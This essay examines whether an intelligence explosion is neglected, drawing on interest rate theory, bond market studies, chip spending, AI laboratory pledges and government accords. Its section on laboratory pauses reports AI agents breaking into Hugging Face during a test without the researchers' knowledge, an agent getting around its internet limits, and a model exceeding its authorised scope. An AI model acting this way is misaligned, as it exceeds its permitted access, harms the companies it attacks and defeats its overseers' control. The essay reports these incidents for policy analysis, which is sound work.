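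A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts a number on this:

real interest rate = time preference + curvature × growth of consumption

Time preference is how much people favour the present simply because it comes first. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. At a curvature of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

With a time preference of 1 percent and a curvature of 1, the interest rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent, and 11 percent if they expect growth of 10 percent. In the second case, someone who consumes 100 this year and expects to consume 110 next year values an extra dollar next year only 100/110 as much as one this year, and slightly less still because they have to wait for it. To give up a dollar now, they would want about $1.11 back next year, which is a return of about 11 percent.

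The formula adds the yearly probability of extinction to the rate. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so it would raise the rate by roughly one percentage point. That increase is noticeable but much smaller than the eight points from explosive growth.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or the market was badly wrong. But "unlikely" leaves room for quite a large probability. Suppose growth will be either 2 percent or 10 percent for the next thirty years, and investors don't know which. The same assumptions give these returns on a thirty-year bond:

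| Chance of 10% growth | Yearly real return |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A 20 percent chance of an enormous boom raises the bond's return by only 0.7 percentage points. People would be 17 times as rich after thirty years of 10 percent growth, so they would barely notice the bond's payment. They would value it much more if growth were 2 percent, which would leave them less than twice as rich. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on what the payment would be worth to investors if growth stayed ordinary. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but poor evidence that they give it no chance.

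Other factors also make it hard to infer beliefs from interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to a treatment that added twenty healthy years to life, people might save more to afford it. Uncertainty also encourages saving, since people who fear losing their jobs to AI want money in reserve. And few people who fear extinction will borrow heavily, because they would have to repay the debt if they were wrong.

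Thiel's point that nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end matters less for a bet on rising interest rates, which pays off as soon as other investors become worried.

### Bond prices around new models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so a better test is whether rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the yields on US government bonds, the yearly returns to buyers at the current price. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

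Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. It began slightly before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models. To rule out coincidence, the economists compared the release dates with other dates in the same year and checked that no three releases accounted for the pattern.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. If the site's median date for general AI moved earlier around a release, they counted that release as good news about the speed of progress. The drop was concentrated around those releases. They conclude that investors in aggregate do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection with AI.

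The fall in yields is puzzling, since both explosive growth and extinction should push them up. In the economists' simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. Neither is what one would expect from good news about AI. If thirty releases had each permanently lowered expected growth by that much, the total reduction would be about 1.5 points, most of the 2 percent in the example above. That is hard to believe, so either the effects fade or the model is too simple.

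Falling yields may also be compatible with optimism about growth. The gains may go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of their income and buy bonds with it. Or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, dispute that falling yields must mean lower hopes for growth. The 2025 version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi found that company bond yields fell as well, which better government finances would explain less directly.

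The kind of release also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which builds on the first version of the study, found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control but rose when they released models anyone could download. Any theory of what investors believe about AI has to explain this difference too. For now, the bond market shows that investors pay attention to AI progress, but not that they expect a Singularity.

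### What the spending on chips implies

Companies have moved far more money than bondholders. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon plan to make $725 billion in capital investments in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Wachter and Wachter (2026, cited in Andrews and Farboodi) argue that such spending, combined with the industry's own forecasts, implies an expectation of high but very uncertain economic growth.

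The spending alone doesn't imply an explosion. If all $725 billion went on equipment that lasted five years, and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the equipment would have to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs. That is roughly 0.6 percent of the American economy, which would make AI a very large but ordinary industry. The growth in spending is harder to justify that way, because three more years of 77 percent growth would bring the yearly figure to $4 trillion, and nobody could expect to earn that back without a much larger economy.

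The companies investing in AI would do so even if they doubted that a singularity would happen. A search company that fears losing customers to a rival's chatbot has enough reason to buy chips. Capital spending is therefore strong evidence that companies expect AI to be useful, but weak evidence about what they think will happen when AI can do its own research.

### The laboratories' promises and pauses

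For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who warned of catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the researchers' knowledge.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to having the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised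 to slow down alone. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, and that each could simply stop.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor, 2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta meanwhile implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

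OpenAI did stop some work, which set back its own plans. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September it again halted training of its most capable models, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

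These pauses are stronger evidence of concern than any essay, because each one gave competitors time to catch up. But OpenAI was responding to agents that had escaped their restrictions, which could happen even if no intelligence explosion were near. It also decided for itself when to pause and resume.

### Governments

The word "superintelligence" now appears in official documents. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

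A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such talks could lead to limits that neither country would accept alone, though the announcement contained none.

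Trump has refused to slow AI down. In the week of the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" it and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Legislators elsewhere have passed binding rules, but on other matters.

| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Outside evaluators in the laboratory | The companies themselves |
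| OpenAI's pause in training | Better safeguards before training resumes | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Nobody |
| US and China dialogue | Talks and a channel for incidents | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | New York State |
| EU rules on high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Checks on AI used in areas such as hiring | European regulators |

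The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Neither those rules nor the New York law limits how much of its research a company may hand over to AI, or how fast.

### Is the possibility still neglected?

The charge that the singularity is neglected is out of date if it means that nobody discusses it. The head of a leading laboratory says that self-improvement has begun, economists search the bond market for signs of it, and two governments have agreed to talk about superintelligence or something close to it. A decade ago, half of the researchers asked about an intelligence explosion already thought the argument for it might well be right.

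The complaint of neglect is still fair where the speed of change matters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI progress to slow, and interest rates are too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth. Both judgements may be sound, so they do not prove neglect. The gap is clearer among governments, because their binding rules cover incidents, safety plans and particular uses of AI. Neither the accord nor the New York and European rules would require anyone to slow down if a laboratory's systems began to double their own efficiency every few months.

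The events of September worked much like the fire alarm that Yudkowsky claims AGI will not have. Hundreds of agents attacked a company, and within weeks it was respectable to worry. But that worry was about control, and an acceleration inside a laboratory might not set off a comparable alarm, because rising scores and faster research look like success to the people who would have to report them.
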